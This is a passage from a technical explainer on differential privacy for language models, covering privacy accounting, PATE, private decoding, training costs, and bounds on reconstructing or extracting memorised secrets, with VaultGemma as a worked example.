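The formula holds in the limit where T grows and q√T approaches a constant (0.32 in the example), with batches drawn by independent sampling. At a finite T it is an estimate, and it can overstate the protection. The privacy loss of a sampled step is usually tiny and occasionally large, so large totals are somewhat more common than a normal curve predicts. When σ is small, the formula instead gives a μ that is far too high. At σ = 0.3, with the other settings unchanged, it gives 82, but even against an attacker who knew exactly which ten steps had used Alice's record, μ would be only 10.5.

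### Keeping the account exactly

Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant. In effect, it adds up the Rényi divergences of the training steps at each of many orders, then converts the total to an ε at whichever order gives the smallest value. For a run with q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives an ε of 1.26, compared with 9.34 from an older composition theorem and about 0.94 from the Gaussian approximation.

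Numerical accountants work with the whole distribution of the privacy loss instead of its moments. The total loss is a sum over steps, so its distribution is the convolution of the single-step distributions, as *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) explains. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) shows how to compute this quickly with Fourier transforms. Software has to round the losses to a grid, but it can bound the rounding error, so the result is a valid guarantee for the actual number of steps. This method also avoids most of the looseness added by converting from Rényi divergence. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) calls the resulting guarantees much tighter. The Gaussian formula is fine for planning a run, but a published ε should come from a numerical accountant, as *VaultGemma*'s does.

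Better accounting improves the guarantee one can prove for a model without changing the model. For a handwritten-digit classifier with 97.0% accuracy, Bu and colleagues report an ε of 7.10 using the moments accountant and 5.07 using their approximation. A trainer with a fixed target ε can use the difference to add less noise.

### Teachers that vote

*Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016) presents Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), which adds no noise while training on the private data. The trainer splits that data into, say, 250 separate parts and trains an ordinary model, called a teacher, on each. Every teacher then votes on the class of an unlabelled public example. The trainer adds random noise to the vote counts and releases only the class with the highest noisy count. A student model trains on public examples labelled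 this way, and the trainer publishes only the student.

Alice's record is in one part of the data, so it can affect only one teacher. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (2021) calls this the critical observation behind the privacy analysis. If 200 teachers vote for one class and 50 for another, changing her record can narrow the margin by at most 2, from 150 to 148. Laplace noise of scale 20 (a typical size of about 20) overturns a margin of 150 about once in 800 times. At that scale, each answer satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = 0.1. For 100 answers, the paper's composition formula gives an ε of 5.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

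A hundred labels are not many to train on. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) gets more labels from the same privacy budget by switching to Gaussian noise and answering only when the teachers largely agree. Those answers are the most likely to be right, and they also use the least privacy budget, because one vote hardly affects the result when 240 of 250 teachers agree. Another version skips questions that the student can already answer with confidence.

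PATE needs public examples that resemble the private ones, and each teacher learns from only a small share of the data. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025), a review, mentions a claim that PATE beats DP-SGD at the same ε. It also warns that private training makes results vary more from run to run, and calls for statistical tests before accepting such a comparison.

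### Adding noise at query time

A company that keeps its model behind an interface could randomise each answer it gives to users instead of training a student model. This method is called private prediction, and its guarantee covers only the transcript of queries and answers. *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) stresses that private training also protects against an attacker who holds the weights.

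*Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models* (2022) proposes a light version that perturbs the next-token probabilities of a single model. If nothing limits how much one record can affect training, the perturbation has to be drastic. Suppose the company mixes the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over 50,000 tokens, with 10% weight on the uniform part. In the worst case, the model gives a certain token probability 1 if Alice's record was in the training data and 0 if it wasn't. After mixing, the two probabilities still differ by a factor of 450,000, which is an ε of about 13 for one token. To reach ε = 1, the mixture would have to be more than 99.99% uniform, and the output would be gibberish.

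An ensemble helps for the same reason as in PATE. *Submix* (2022) and the later PMixED train several models on separate parts of the private data and mix their predictions with those of a public model. Submix lets the private models contribute more where they agree. PMixED fixes a privacy budget and a number of queries in advance, so the more tokens it has to generate, the closer each prediction must stay to the public model's. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that generating a passage of text involves hundreds of releases, each conditioned on the ones before.

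*Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) calculates each query's privacy loss from what the answer actually reveals, and uses the public model alone for queries that would reveal too much. It reports 100,000 queries at a total ε of 5.248, with a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) almost 2.5 below that of DP-SGD. That is a large number for this approach, but each query yields one token, so 100,000 queries produce only 200 answers of 500 tokens. A popular chatbot would reach that limit almost at once, whereas a model trained with DP-SGD can answer any number of queries with no further privacy loss.

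### What private training costs

Every weight gets its own noise, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. For a billion weights and σ = 1, it is about 32,000 times C. The sum of B clipped gradients is at most B times C, and much shorter when the gradients point in different directions. With a batch of 1,000, the noise vector would therefore be more than 30 times as long as the summed gradient. VaultGemma used much larger batches, averaging about 518,000 sequences.

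Larger batches reduce the noise in the average gradient only up to a point. That noise is σC/B, but a larger B also raises q, so σ must grow to keep μ fixed. By the Gaussian formula, doubling the batch cuts the noise by 39% if σ starts at 0.5, by 16% if it starts at 1, and by 1% if it starts at 4. For large σ, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is close to 1/σ², and the noise is about C√T/(Nμ), which does not depend on the batch size. The remaining ways to reduce it are more data, fewer steps or a weaker guarantee.

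In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 4.5 million to 778 million weights to fill in missing words, at 18 noise levels. They used the results to predict the loss for other combinations of model size, data, computing and ε. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 10⁸ weights, compared with about 10¹⁰ for ordinary training. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, going beyond about 10²⁰ operations brings little or no benefit. The rule of thumb for ordinary training is about 20 tokens per weight, while private training with ε between 1 and 10 works best with 1,000 to 100,000.

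For a model with a billion weights, McKenna and colleagues suggest data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and about 10²³ operations. These figures are extrapolations, because they ran all their experiments with batches of 1,024 and calculated the effect of larger ones. The extrapolations are probably reasonable, because Google planned VaultGemma with a revised version of their scaling laws and its final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

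Loss and perplexity may not show all the harm that private training does to a model. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on Wikipedia articles that were newer than its pretraining data. They had it write articles on the same topics and checked each claim against the original. On AI topics, 37.7% of claims were correct without differential privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, though the drop at ε = 16 was not statistically significant. The model had scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it had apparently learned no facts about these topics. On science topics, the private models often had better perplexity than the non-private model but still got more facts wrong.

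Fine-tuning a pretrained model takes much less computation than training one from scratch. In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) adapted a code model with 4 billion weights to a company's internal code. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, keeping the noise vector short. On a measure of overlap with the correct code, the model scored 69.3 before fine-tuning, 75.3 after ordinary fine-tuning and 74.8 after private fine-tuning on a hundredth of the examples. But their ε was about 30, and at that level the theorem guarantees almost no protection against inferring membership. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) fine-tuned several code models with ε as low as 0.1. They found slightly higher perplexity and no significant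 change in training time or energy use.

It is unclear how much of the loss in performance from private training is unavoidable. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) proves that in two idealised language-learning tasks, (ε, δ)-differential privacy with a δ that is not too small leaves the rate of learning unchanged as data grows. Because the result covers only rates, constant factors could still make private training perform much worse at any realistic amount of data.

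### What the proof assumes

The privacy guarantee holds only if the code implements the algorithm correctly. An accountant computes ε from q, σ, T and δ alone, so it gives the same ε for a correct program as for one that clips after averaging or reuses its random numbers. Computer-checked proofs only partly address this problem. The version of DP-SGD in *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* adds noise to each example's gradient and updates the weights after every example, while the algorithm used in practice adds noise once per batch.

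**The analysis requires each record to be sampled into each batch independently.** Most training software instead shuffles the data and cuts it into equal batches, because independent sampling is slow on large datasets and gives batches of varying size. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged that they analysed independent sampling while practice used shuffling. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the difference in privacy can be substantial. Suppose a pass over the data has M batches and independent sampling includes each record in a batch with probability q = 1/M. There is then about a 37% chance that no batch contains Alice's record, which caps every test's advantage at about 0.63 however little noise is added. Shuffling puts her record in exactly one batch, unless it is among any leftovers that don't fill a batch, so the cap disappears.

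Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, use this to derive a minimum noise level. Among M noisy sums, the largest deviation due to noise alone is roughly σC√(2 ln M). Alice's record can shift one of the sums by C. If σ is below 1/√(2 ln M), that sum tends to stand out to an attacker who watches every step. For 1,000 steps, either σ is at least 0.27 or some test has an advantage of at least 0.45. For 100,000 steps, the minimum σ falls only to 0.21. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the assumption that the attacker sees every update, and do not regard it as inherent to DP-SGD.

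Independent sampling is possible at scale, at least approximately. VaultGemma's training program drew its batches independently, then padded or cut them to a fixed size, and the privacy analysis matched this procedure.

**The guarantee must cover every stage that uses the private data.** Choosing the clipping length or learning rate through trial runs on the private data releases more information about that data, as does publishing the best of several private models. The stated ε is too low unless the privacy accounting includes these steps.

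Pretraining is the largest training stage that people leave out of the guarantee. When a company fine-tunes public weights with DP-SGD, the neighbouring datasets differ only in the fine-tuning data, and the pretrained weights are the same in both. If Alice's email was in the pretraining data, the guarantee does not cover it at any ε, and the model may recite it after fine-tuning as it did before. A record that is in both the pretraining and fine-tuning data gets no real protection either, since removing it from the fine-tuning data leaves it in the pretraining data. Ramesh and colleagues chose a model with published pretraining data for this reason, but many developers do not publish theirs, so their customers cannot check for overlap. Privacy remains a concern even when the pretraining text is public because, as McKenna and colleagues note, much of it comes from the internet without its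 authors' explicit consent.

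## When the bound prevents extraction of a memorised secret

Membership of a social network is usually public, so Alice gains little from hiding that her account was in the training data, but she wants to keep the content of her private messages secret. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) use this case in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* to argue that a trainer who only needs to prevent the recovery of content can add less noise. An attacker testing membership needs to learn only one bit, whereas a random ten-digit number holds about 33 bits, so an ε of 8 could still protect Alice's number in the earlier example.

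### Reconstruction robustness

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes turned this idea into a definition in 2022, which Hayes and colleagues restate. As in the membership test, the attacker knows everything except one record. They also have a prior π, a probability distribution over what the missing record Z might be. The trainer runs the procedure on the known records plus Z and releases the result w, from which the attacker computes a guess R(w). The procedure is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if, whatever the known records and whatever the attack,

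$$\Pr[\rho(Z, R(w)) \le \eta] \le \gamma$$

Here ρ measures how far the guess is from the truth, and η is the largest error at which the guess still counts as a success. Only an exact match would count for a phone number, but a close likeness might be enough for a photograph.

A value of γ is hard to interpret without the baseline guess probability κ, which is the attacker's chance of success with the best guess that π allows, ignoring the model. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car, where an attacker may only want the four digits on the licence plate. There are 10,000 combinations, so κ is 1 in 10,000 if all are equally likely.

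Pure differential privacy limits γ to e^ε · κ. If the trainer leaves Z out, the attack's guess cannot depend on Z, so it is right with probability at most κ. Putting Z back multiplies the probability of any event, including a correct guess, by at most e^ε. At ε = 2, the chance of recovering the plate rises from 0.01% to at most about 0.07%.

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes also proved a version for Rényi divergence. If the divergence of order α is at most D, then γ is at most (e^D · κ)^(1 − 1/α), which is the limit on events from the table of divergences with κ in place of Q(S). For DP-SGD with T steps that each use the whole dataset, the best choice of order gives

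$$\gamma \le \exp\left(-\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\kappa)} - \sqrt{T/(2\sigma^2)}\right)^2\right)$$

as long as the first square root is the larger one. Otherwise the bound is 1 and excludes nothing. With 100 steps and a noise multiplier of 10, the formula limits recovery of the licence plate to 0.44%. For a secret with only ten equally likely values, the limit is 52%.

### Equal ε, unequal risk

Hayes and colleagues tightened this bound by comparing the two output distributions directly. When the target is missing from the data, the attack guesses it correctly with probability at most κ. Treating a correct guess as evidence that the target is present therefore gives a membership test with a false-alarm rate of at most κ. The trade-off function f then limits the probability of a correct guess to 1 − f(κ) when the target is present. In the run with 100 steps, f is the Gaussian curve with μ = 1, and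 the limit falls from 0.44% to 0.33% for the licence plate and from 52% to 39% for the secret with ten values. There is no simple formula when each step uses a random batch, so Hayes and colleagues estimate the bound by simulation.

They also built an attack to see how close an attacker can get to the bound. The attacker has a shortlist of candidates and sees the noisy sum of gradients from every step. The attacker subtracts the gradients of all the known records from each sum, then picks the candidate whose clipped gradient best matches the remainders across the whole run. Against classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack came very close to the bound at ε = 1, 10 and 100 with ten candidates. The older Rényi bound did not rule out any success rate at ε = 10 or 100. Real attackers rarely see the gradients, though, and an earlier attack that used only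 the final weights failed at every reasonable privacy setting.

A larger ε can be worth tolerating because it makes these classifiers more accurate. Their accuracy was 62% at ε = 1, 89% at ε = 10 and 94% without privacy. If each step uses the whole dataset, ε = 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a μ of about 2. The Gaussian curve then allows a success rate of up to 76% for an attacker with ten candidates, but limits the chance of recovering a random ten-digit number to less than 7 in a million. Whether ε = 10 is acceptable therefore depends on what the trainer wants to protect.

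Whether the bound prevents extraction also depends on how the trainer arrived at that ε. Hayes and colleagues fixed δ at 10⁻⁵ and the number of steps at 100, then varied the probability q that a record enters a batch, adjusting the noise each time to keep ε at 4. With ten candidates, a random guess succeeds 10% of the time.

| Sampling probability q | Bound on success | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
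| 0.01 | about 20% | about 15% |
| 0.99 | about 35% | about 32% |

On their own, ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ would only limit the attacker's success rate to 98%, so they are a poor guide to the risk in either run. At a δ this small, ε mostly reflects rare outcomes with a very large privacy loss, while the attacker's chance of picking the right candidate out of ten depends on typical outcomes. At q = 0.01, the target's record may never enter a batch, and then the attacker can only guess. A trainer who publishes q, σ and T along with ε lets others calculate the risk for a particular secret.

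### Extraction from a language model

Che and colleagues adapt the bound to an attacker who can hold a long conversation with a language model and then make several guesses. In their extraction game, a training document consists of a public opening and a secret continuation z, such as "Alice's phone number is" followed by the number. The attacker may send any number of prompts, choose each one based on earlier replies, and sample the replies in any way. They then list at most m candidates and succeed if z is on the list.

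The list budget m is the number of guesses an attacker gets, and prompts to the model don't count towards it. A thief who gets three tries at a PIN before the card locks has a list budget of 3, however long they spent questioning the model. The baseline κ is now the highest total probability that the prior gives to any list of m values.

The prior has to reflect everything the attacker knows apart from the model, including the rest of the training data. If another document contains the first six digits of Alice's ten-digit number, κ for a single guess rises from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 10,000. The bound then limits only what her own document adds to what the attacker already knows. Che and colleagues acknowledge that κ is hard to estimate when many documents are related to the secret.

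Their theorem states that if training is f-differentially private, every such attack satisfies

$$\Pr[z \text{ is on the list}] \le 1 - f(\kappa)$$

For the proof, fix the secret and all the other documents. The chance that an attack ends with z on the list depends only on the model, so it is a test in the sense of the earlier sections. Suppose this chance averages a over models trained without Alice's document. Then it averages at most 1 − f(a) over models trained with the document.

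The last step is to average over the possible secrets. The function 1 − f is concave, so the average of 1 − f(a) is at most 1 − f evaluated at the average of a. The average of a is at most κ, because a model trained without the document produces a list that is independent of z, and no list of m values has a prior probability above κ.

For the usual guarantees the theorem gives

| Guarantee | Highest chance of extraction |
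|---|---|
| Pure ε-differential privacy | the smaller of e^ε · κ and 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − κ) |
| (ε, δ)-differential privacy | at most δ + e^ε · κ |
| Gaussian differential privacy | Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ) |

If the secret is a random ten-digit number and the attacker has one guess, κ is 1 in 10 billion. At ε = 2 and δ = 0, e^ε is about 7.4, so the attacker recovers the number with a probability of at most 7.4 in 10 billion. If the secret is instead an evenly balanced yes-or-no fact, such as whether Alice has a certain illness, κ is 1/2. Then e^ε · κ is above 1, so the other expression applies and gives a bound of 1 − e⁻²/2, or about 93%. An attacker who is right 93% of the time has learned most of what there was to learn about Alice's illness, so the guarantee gives her little protection.

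| Secret, with one guess | Without the model | Limit at ε = 2 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ten-digit number | 1 in 10 billion | 7.4 in 10 billion | 3 in 10 million |
| Random four-digit PIN | 0.01% | 0.07% | 30% |
| One of ten equally likely values | 10% | 74% | 99.97% |
| Evenly balanced yes-or-no fact | 50% | 93% | 99.98% |

The 93% is higher than the 88% that Bayes' rule gave earlier for an even prior at ε = 2 because the two calculations cover different guesses. The earlier attacker guessed whether Alice's record was in the data at all, while this one chooses between two versions of her record. Che and colleagues use the add-or-remove convention, which puts those versions two steps apart. If the stated ε covers replacing a record, the limit for the yes-or-no fact is also 88%.

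For secrets that are very hard to guess, δ can matter more than ε. At a common δ of 10⁻⁵, the upper bound on the probability of recovering a random ten-digit number is about 1 in 100,000, nearly all of it due to δ. VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ is small enough not to dominate the bound. With its ε of 2, the bound is 8.5 in 10 billion, provided that the number occurs in only one training sequence.

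The theorem limits an attacker's average chance of extracting the number, taken over secrets and training runs. An unlucky run can still produce a model from which the number is easy to extract, but such runs are rare. If the average chance is 7.4 in 10 billion, then at most 7.4 runs in 100 million can give an attacker a chance of 1% or more.

### How unpredictable a secret must be

A trainer may prefer to start from a tolerable risk τ and ask which secrets the guarantee protects. The answer depends on the secret's min-entropy H, defined as −log₂ of the probability of its most likely value. A random ten-digit number has a min-entropy of 33.2 bits, and an evenly balanced yes-or-no fact has 1 bit. No list of m values can have a total probability above m · 2^(−H). Under pure differential privacy, the chance of extraction is therefore at most e^ε · m · 2^(−H), and it stays at or below τ if

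$$H \ge \varepsilon \log_2 e + \log_2(m/\tau)$$

For the same protection, a secret needs about 1.44 more bits for each unit added to ε and one more bit each time the number of guesses doubles. To keep the risk from a single guess below 1%, it needs 9.5 bits at ε = 2 and 18.2 bits at ε = 8. A random PIN, with 13.3 bits, meets this standard at ε = 2 but not at ε = 8. The ten-digit number meets it up to an ε of about 18, where differential privacy no longer offers useful protection against membership inference.

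Che and colleagues show that this condition is exact when all values of the secret are equally likely and τ is at most one half. Below the threshold, some differentially private procedure lets an attacker exceed the risk τ. When the attacker has one guess among N values and N is well above e^ε, this procedure is a form of randomised response that publishes the true secret with probability e^ε/N and otherwise publishes a wrong value chosen at random. Real training is unlikely to leak the secret this efficiently, so real attacks may succeed far less often than the bound allows.

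A secret whose values are not equally likely can be safe below the threshold, because the m most likely values need not all be as likely as the top one. Che and colleagues simulated a secret with a min-entropy of 2.5 bits and gave the attacker four guesses. If every guess were as likely as the best one, κ would be 0.71, but it was actually 0.355. At ε = 1, the theorem limits the attacker's success rate to 76%, and the simulated attacker succeeded 41% of the time. Under the same procedure, an attacker recovered a secret with 1,024 equally likely values only about 1% of the time. The 41% success rate is consistent with the stated ε, so anyone who tests a privacy claim by planting secrets has to plant ones that are hard to guess.

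### A cap on counterfactual memorisation

The same kind of argument limits counterfactual memorisation. Any score between 0 and 1 can serve as a test of whether the model was trained on an example, so training on the example cannot change its average score by more than the best advantage any such test can achieve. Under pure differential privacy, this limit is tanh(ε/2). Che and colleagues prove that no lower limit is possible, even for scores that use only the model's predictions along the example. The limit is higher for text that occurs several times in the training data.

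This bound requires the score to have an upper limit. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, which has no upper limit. Suppose randomised response decides whether the released model gives a certain token probability t or a much smaller probability s. The average loss then differs between the two datasets by tanh(ε/2) · ln(t/s), which grows without bound as s approaches zero. Cutting off the loss at some maximum M caps the difference in average loss at M · tanh(ε/2).

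Che and colleagues tested the cap by fine-tuning a language model with 410 million weights at values of ε between 0.05 and 16. Counterfactual memorisation never exceeded 0.006 in absolute value, and they extracted nothing. Most of these results are weak evidence for the theorem, because the cap is already 0.96 at ε = 4 and almost any result would satisfy it. A violation would have been visible in only eight of the 28 settings, and none of those eight showed one. Without privacy, memorisation reached 0.55 for text inserted eight times, but only 0.007 for text inserted once.

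At ε = 8, the cap on memorisation rules out almost no memorisation scores, but the extraction bound still protects a random ten-digit number. A model could in principle have a very high memorisation score on Alice's document without revealing her number.

### Memorisation without extraction, and extraction without a high score

Che and colleagues construct a model that does this. Suppose the secret is ten tokens long. At each position, the model trained on the document gives a probability of 1/4 each to the true token and three random decoys. A model trained without the document also has four equally likely tokens at each position, but all four are random, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it gives the true token an average probability of 1/50,000. The average probability of the true token differs by about 0.25 between the two models, which is substantial counterfactual memorisation.

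An attacker who reads every weight still cannot identify the secret. The model assigns equal probability to 4¹⁰ sequences, and nothing in the weights distinguishes the true one from the others, so a guess has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

Che and colleagues then trained the model with 410 million weights on data of this kind, with 256 equally likely continuations. The true continuation had a memorisation score of 0.18, and a loss-based detector separated it perfectly from text the model had not seen. Taking the most likely token at each position did not recover it. A list of 16 candidates contained it in one of 16 trials, the rate expected by chance, although 16 trials are too few to estimate the rate well.

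This example fails if the model gives the true token a clearly higher probability than the decoys at each position, because an attacker can then recover the secret by following the most likely tokens. Training normally raises the true token's probability relative to every alternative, so I expect cases like the example to be rare in practice. Che and colleagues leave open whether they ever arise from natural data.

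Memorisation scores can also miss text that an attacker can extract, which is the more worrying failure for anyone who relies on them as a safety check. A loss-based score depends only on the model's predictions along the document itself, but the model may reveal the document in response to other inputs. Che and colleagues could therefore keep every loss-based score at zero for text that an attacker can fully extract.

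Fine-tuned models with about 1.5 billion weights gave much the same result. Attackers recovered nearly all the secrets, while a standard check that prompts the model with the document's opening found almost nothing. Membership detectors based on loss missed most of the short secrets but caught nearly all the 16-token ones. The scores were low but did not reach the exact zero of the theorem. The result assumes that someone controls the training run and wants the model to pass the check, so it is little evidence of how often honest training leads to the same outcome.

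Differential privacy prevents the reliable extraction of memorised secrets that are hard to guess. The bound 1 − f(κ) on the probability of extraction holds for every prompt and every method of reading the model, so no one can reliably extract a random ten-digit number from a model trained with ε = 2, whatever the scores are. Someone outside the company would still have to trust that the trainer trained the model this way.

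### Counting queries to an API

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) argues that indistinguishability is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent extraction from models behind an application programming interface (API), where users send prompts and receive text. This appears to conflict with the extraction bound, but the paper defines extraction in terms of how likely a piece of text is in total, whereas differential privacy limits how much more likely the text becomes because the model trained on it. A model may recite a passage from a famous book with high probability even if a particular copy was not in the training data, and the copyright owner may still object.

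Their proof compares two upper limits. One is the best advantage in a membership test, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). The other is the chance of recovering a text that an attacker could guess with probability p₀, for which they quote e^ε/(e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀). The limit on recovery is the higher of the two exactly when

$$p_0 > \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}{3e^{\varepsilon} - 1}$$

This threshold is 30% at ε = 2 and never exceeds one third. At ε = 0.1 it is only 4.5%, but a low threshold does not mean that private training has leaked anything. At that ε, if p₀ is 5%, access to the model can raise an attacker's chance of recovering the secret from 5% to at most 5.5%.

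Comparing upper limits is fairly weak proof, because a higher limit on recovery does not mean that any attack reaches it. But the claim about sufficiency is easy to accept without that proof, because even at ε = 0, where the training document has no influence, a model can still produce text that is easy to guess.

All such cases must fall below the entropy threshold. By the extraction bound, if a procedure with pure differential privacy lets an attacker succeed with a probability above τ, for a τ of at most one half, then κ must be above e^(−ε) · τ. At ε = 2 and τ = 10%, the attacker could have guessed the secret with a probability of more than about 1.4%, so with a single guess its min-entropy is below about 6.2 bits. A random phone number cannot be a counterexample at these settings. Che and colleagues therefore see no conflict between the two papers.

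The two papers use different games, which complicates the comparison. Liu and colleagues count prompts and treat the protected text as extracted if the model emits it in any context. Che and colleagues allow unlimited prompts, fix the opening of the document and count guesses. Text that may appear anywhere is easier to hit by chance, so κ is higher in Liu and colleagues' game. Any of their counterexamples that can be restated in Che and colleagues' game therefore lies even further below the entropy threshold.

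The claim that indistinguishability is unnecessary fits the bound as well, since a large ε can reveal membership and still protect a ten-digit number.

Liu and colleagues propose (l, b)-inextractability instead of a limit on ε. An API has this property if an attacker needs at least 2^b queries on average to make it emit any given protected sequence of at least l tokens. The idea comes from cryptography, where b bits of security mean that an attack takes about 2^b operations. If the best single query succeeds with probability p, then b is −log₂ p. With b = 32, an attacker would need about 4 billion queries to extract a given sequence. An attacker who would accept any of a million protected sequences might need only about 4,000, because the chances of extracting each one add up.

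To estimate b, Liu and colleagues feed the model the protected text and record the rank of each correct token in its predictions. A token ranked r-th has a probability of at most 1/r, because at least r − 1 other tokens are at least as likely. This remains true when the user changes the sampling settings that APIs commonly offer. If the correct tokens of a three-token sequence rank 1st, 2nd and 4th, one query succeeds with a probability of at most 1/8, and b is at least 3. The estimate is cautious in that it allows the attacker the best settings at every position, which no real attacker could choose without knowing the protected text.

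In another respect, the estimate may not be cautious enough, because it uses the model's predictions only along the protected text, while the definition covers every possible prompt. Liu and colleagues justify this by showing experimentally that optimised prompts hardly did better than the original preceding text. That is reasonable for an honestly trained model. But, like scores based on loss, the estimate could miss a model that reveals the text in response to some unrelated input.

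Liu and colleagues also measured how well membership signals predict extraction from GPT-2, a small model that they had fine-tuned on Enron emails. The plain loss correlated more strongly with extraction than did signals that subtract a second model's loss. This makes sense because the plain loss reflects the text's total likelihood, whereas the difference reflects how much training raised that likelihood.

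Fine-tuning GPT-2 with differential privacy reduced how much they could extract, but lowering ε further did not reduce it by orders of magnitude, particularly for ten-token sequences. They take this as support for their separation. The result may instead reflect that much of the extracted text was easy to guess. Form emails and standard notices were among the most extractable texts, and some text outside the training data was also easy to extract. No value of ε can bring extraction below the rate for a model that never saw the text.

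Methods that make a model less likely to recite text at all can go below that rate, but no theorem guarantees this. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, Liu and colleagues estimated that 20% of sequences from a collection of books were extractable within 2³² queries. The share fell to 0.4% after instruction tuning and further training against verbatim reproduction, and to 0.03% when the API also revealed fewer token probabilities.

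## Repeated text and the choice of privacy unit

Every limit in the previous section assumes that Alice's secret occurs in a single unit of data, but real text is often repeated. Her phone number may be in an email that ten replies quote, in a colleague's contact list and on a club's website. If each training sequence is a unit and five contain the number, a dataset without it differs in five units, and group privacy replaces ε with 5ε. At ε = 2, the permitted probability ratio rises from e², or 7.4, to e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

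How much this matters depends on how hard the secret is to guess. For ε = 2 and δ = 0, the table gives the highest chance of extracting the secret in one guess, with the one-unit limit applied once for each copy.

| Sequences with the secret | Permitted ratio | Random four-digit PIN | Random ten-digit number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.07% | 7.4 in 10 billion |
| 2 | 55 | 0.5% | 5.5 in a billion |
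| 5 | 22,000 | 90% | 2.2 in a million |
| 10 | 485 million | over 99.9% | 4.9% |
| 12 | 26 billion | over 99.9% | 91% |

Five copies are enough to remove any useful protection for the PIN, while the ten-digit number stays protected until about the tenth copy. In Che and colleagues' entropy condition, ε also becomes kε with k copies, so at ε = 2 each further copy requires about 2.9 more bits of min-entropy for the same protection.

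### The exact limit for k copies

As noted earlier, replacing ε with kε overstates how well a test can detect the copies. For pure differential privacy, Che and colleagues derive the exact limit on the advantage:

$$\eta_k = \begin{cases} 1 - e^{-k\varepsilon/2} & \text{if } k \text{ is even} \\[4pt] 1 - \dfrac{2e^{-(k-1)\varepsilon/2}}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1} & \text{if } k \text{ is odd} \end{cases}$$

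The same number caps counterfactual memorisation for any score between 0 and 1. To derive it, suppose a test outputs "in" with probability x when the data contain no copies. One copy can raise this to at most the smaller of e^ε · x and 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − x). For two copies, the largest total rise comes from using the first expression once and then the second:

$$1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - e^{\varepsilon}x) - x = 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$$

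At ε = 1 this is 1 − 1/e, the 0.63 given earlier for two units. The simple bound tanh(kε/2) gives 0.76, but to reach it, training would have to respond to both copies together, for example by changing the model only if both are present. Removing one copy would then have the full effect, which would violate the guarantee for one unit.

A procedure that counts the copies and publishes the count with random whole-number noise reaches the exact limit. Che and colleagues simulated this procedure with two copies at ε = 1 and measured an advantage of 0.631. The improvement over the simple bound matters only when kε is small. For five copies at ε = 2, the exact limit is 0.996 and the simple bound is 0.9999, which makes no practical difference to a trainer.

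### Copies that do not look like copies

Repetition is common in training data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in C4, a collection of web text. They also found that models copied over 1% of their unprompted output word for word from the training data.

Counting only exact copies still gives too small a k. Two issues of a newsletter may have different dates and articles but print the same phone number. Removing that number from the data requires removing both issues, so k is 2 even though the texts differ. The same applies to a fact that several people describe in their own words.

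One person's data can also be spread over many documents. If the privacy unit is a document, ten emails in which Alice mentions her illness count as ten units. If the unit is everything from one person, the emails count as one unit and the stated ε covers all ten together.

Even this larger unit does not cover what other people write about Alice. Suppose Bob and Carol each have an email containing her number. If the attacker is assumed to know their emails already, as in the extraction game of Che and colleagues, κ is close to 1 and the bound allows near-certain extraction. That is reasonable, because removing Alice's data would not remove her number. Comparing instead with a dataset that lacks all three people's data weakens the guarantee from ε = 2 to 3ε = 6.

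### What VaultGemma's guarantee covers

The VaultGemma model is a good test of these distinctions because Google published both its guarantee and its weights. The guarantee (ε = 2, δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) covers a single sequence, and each repeat counts as a separate unit. *VaultGemma* reports that Google, by design, drew more heavily on better sources, so a document could enter the training data up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources.

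For a short document that appears seven times in the training data, group privacy gives an ε of 14 and a δ of about 0.00002. This still limits the chance of extracting a random ten-digit number to about 1 in 7,000, but it gives almost no protection to a PIN. According to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but it can generally provide a fact when many sequences contain relevant information.

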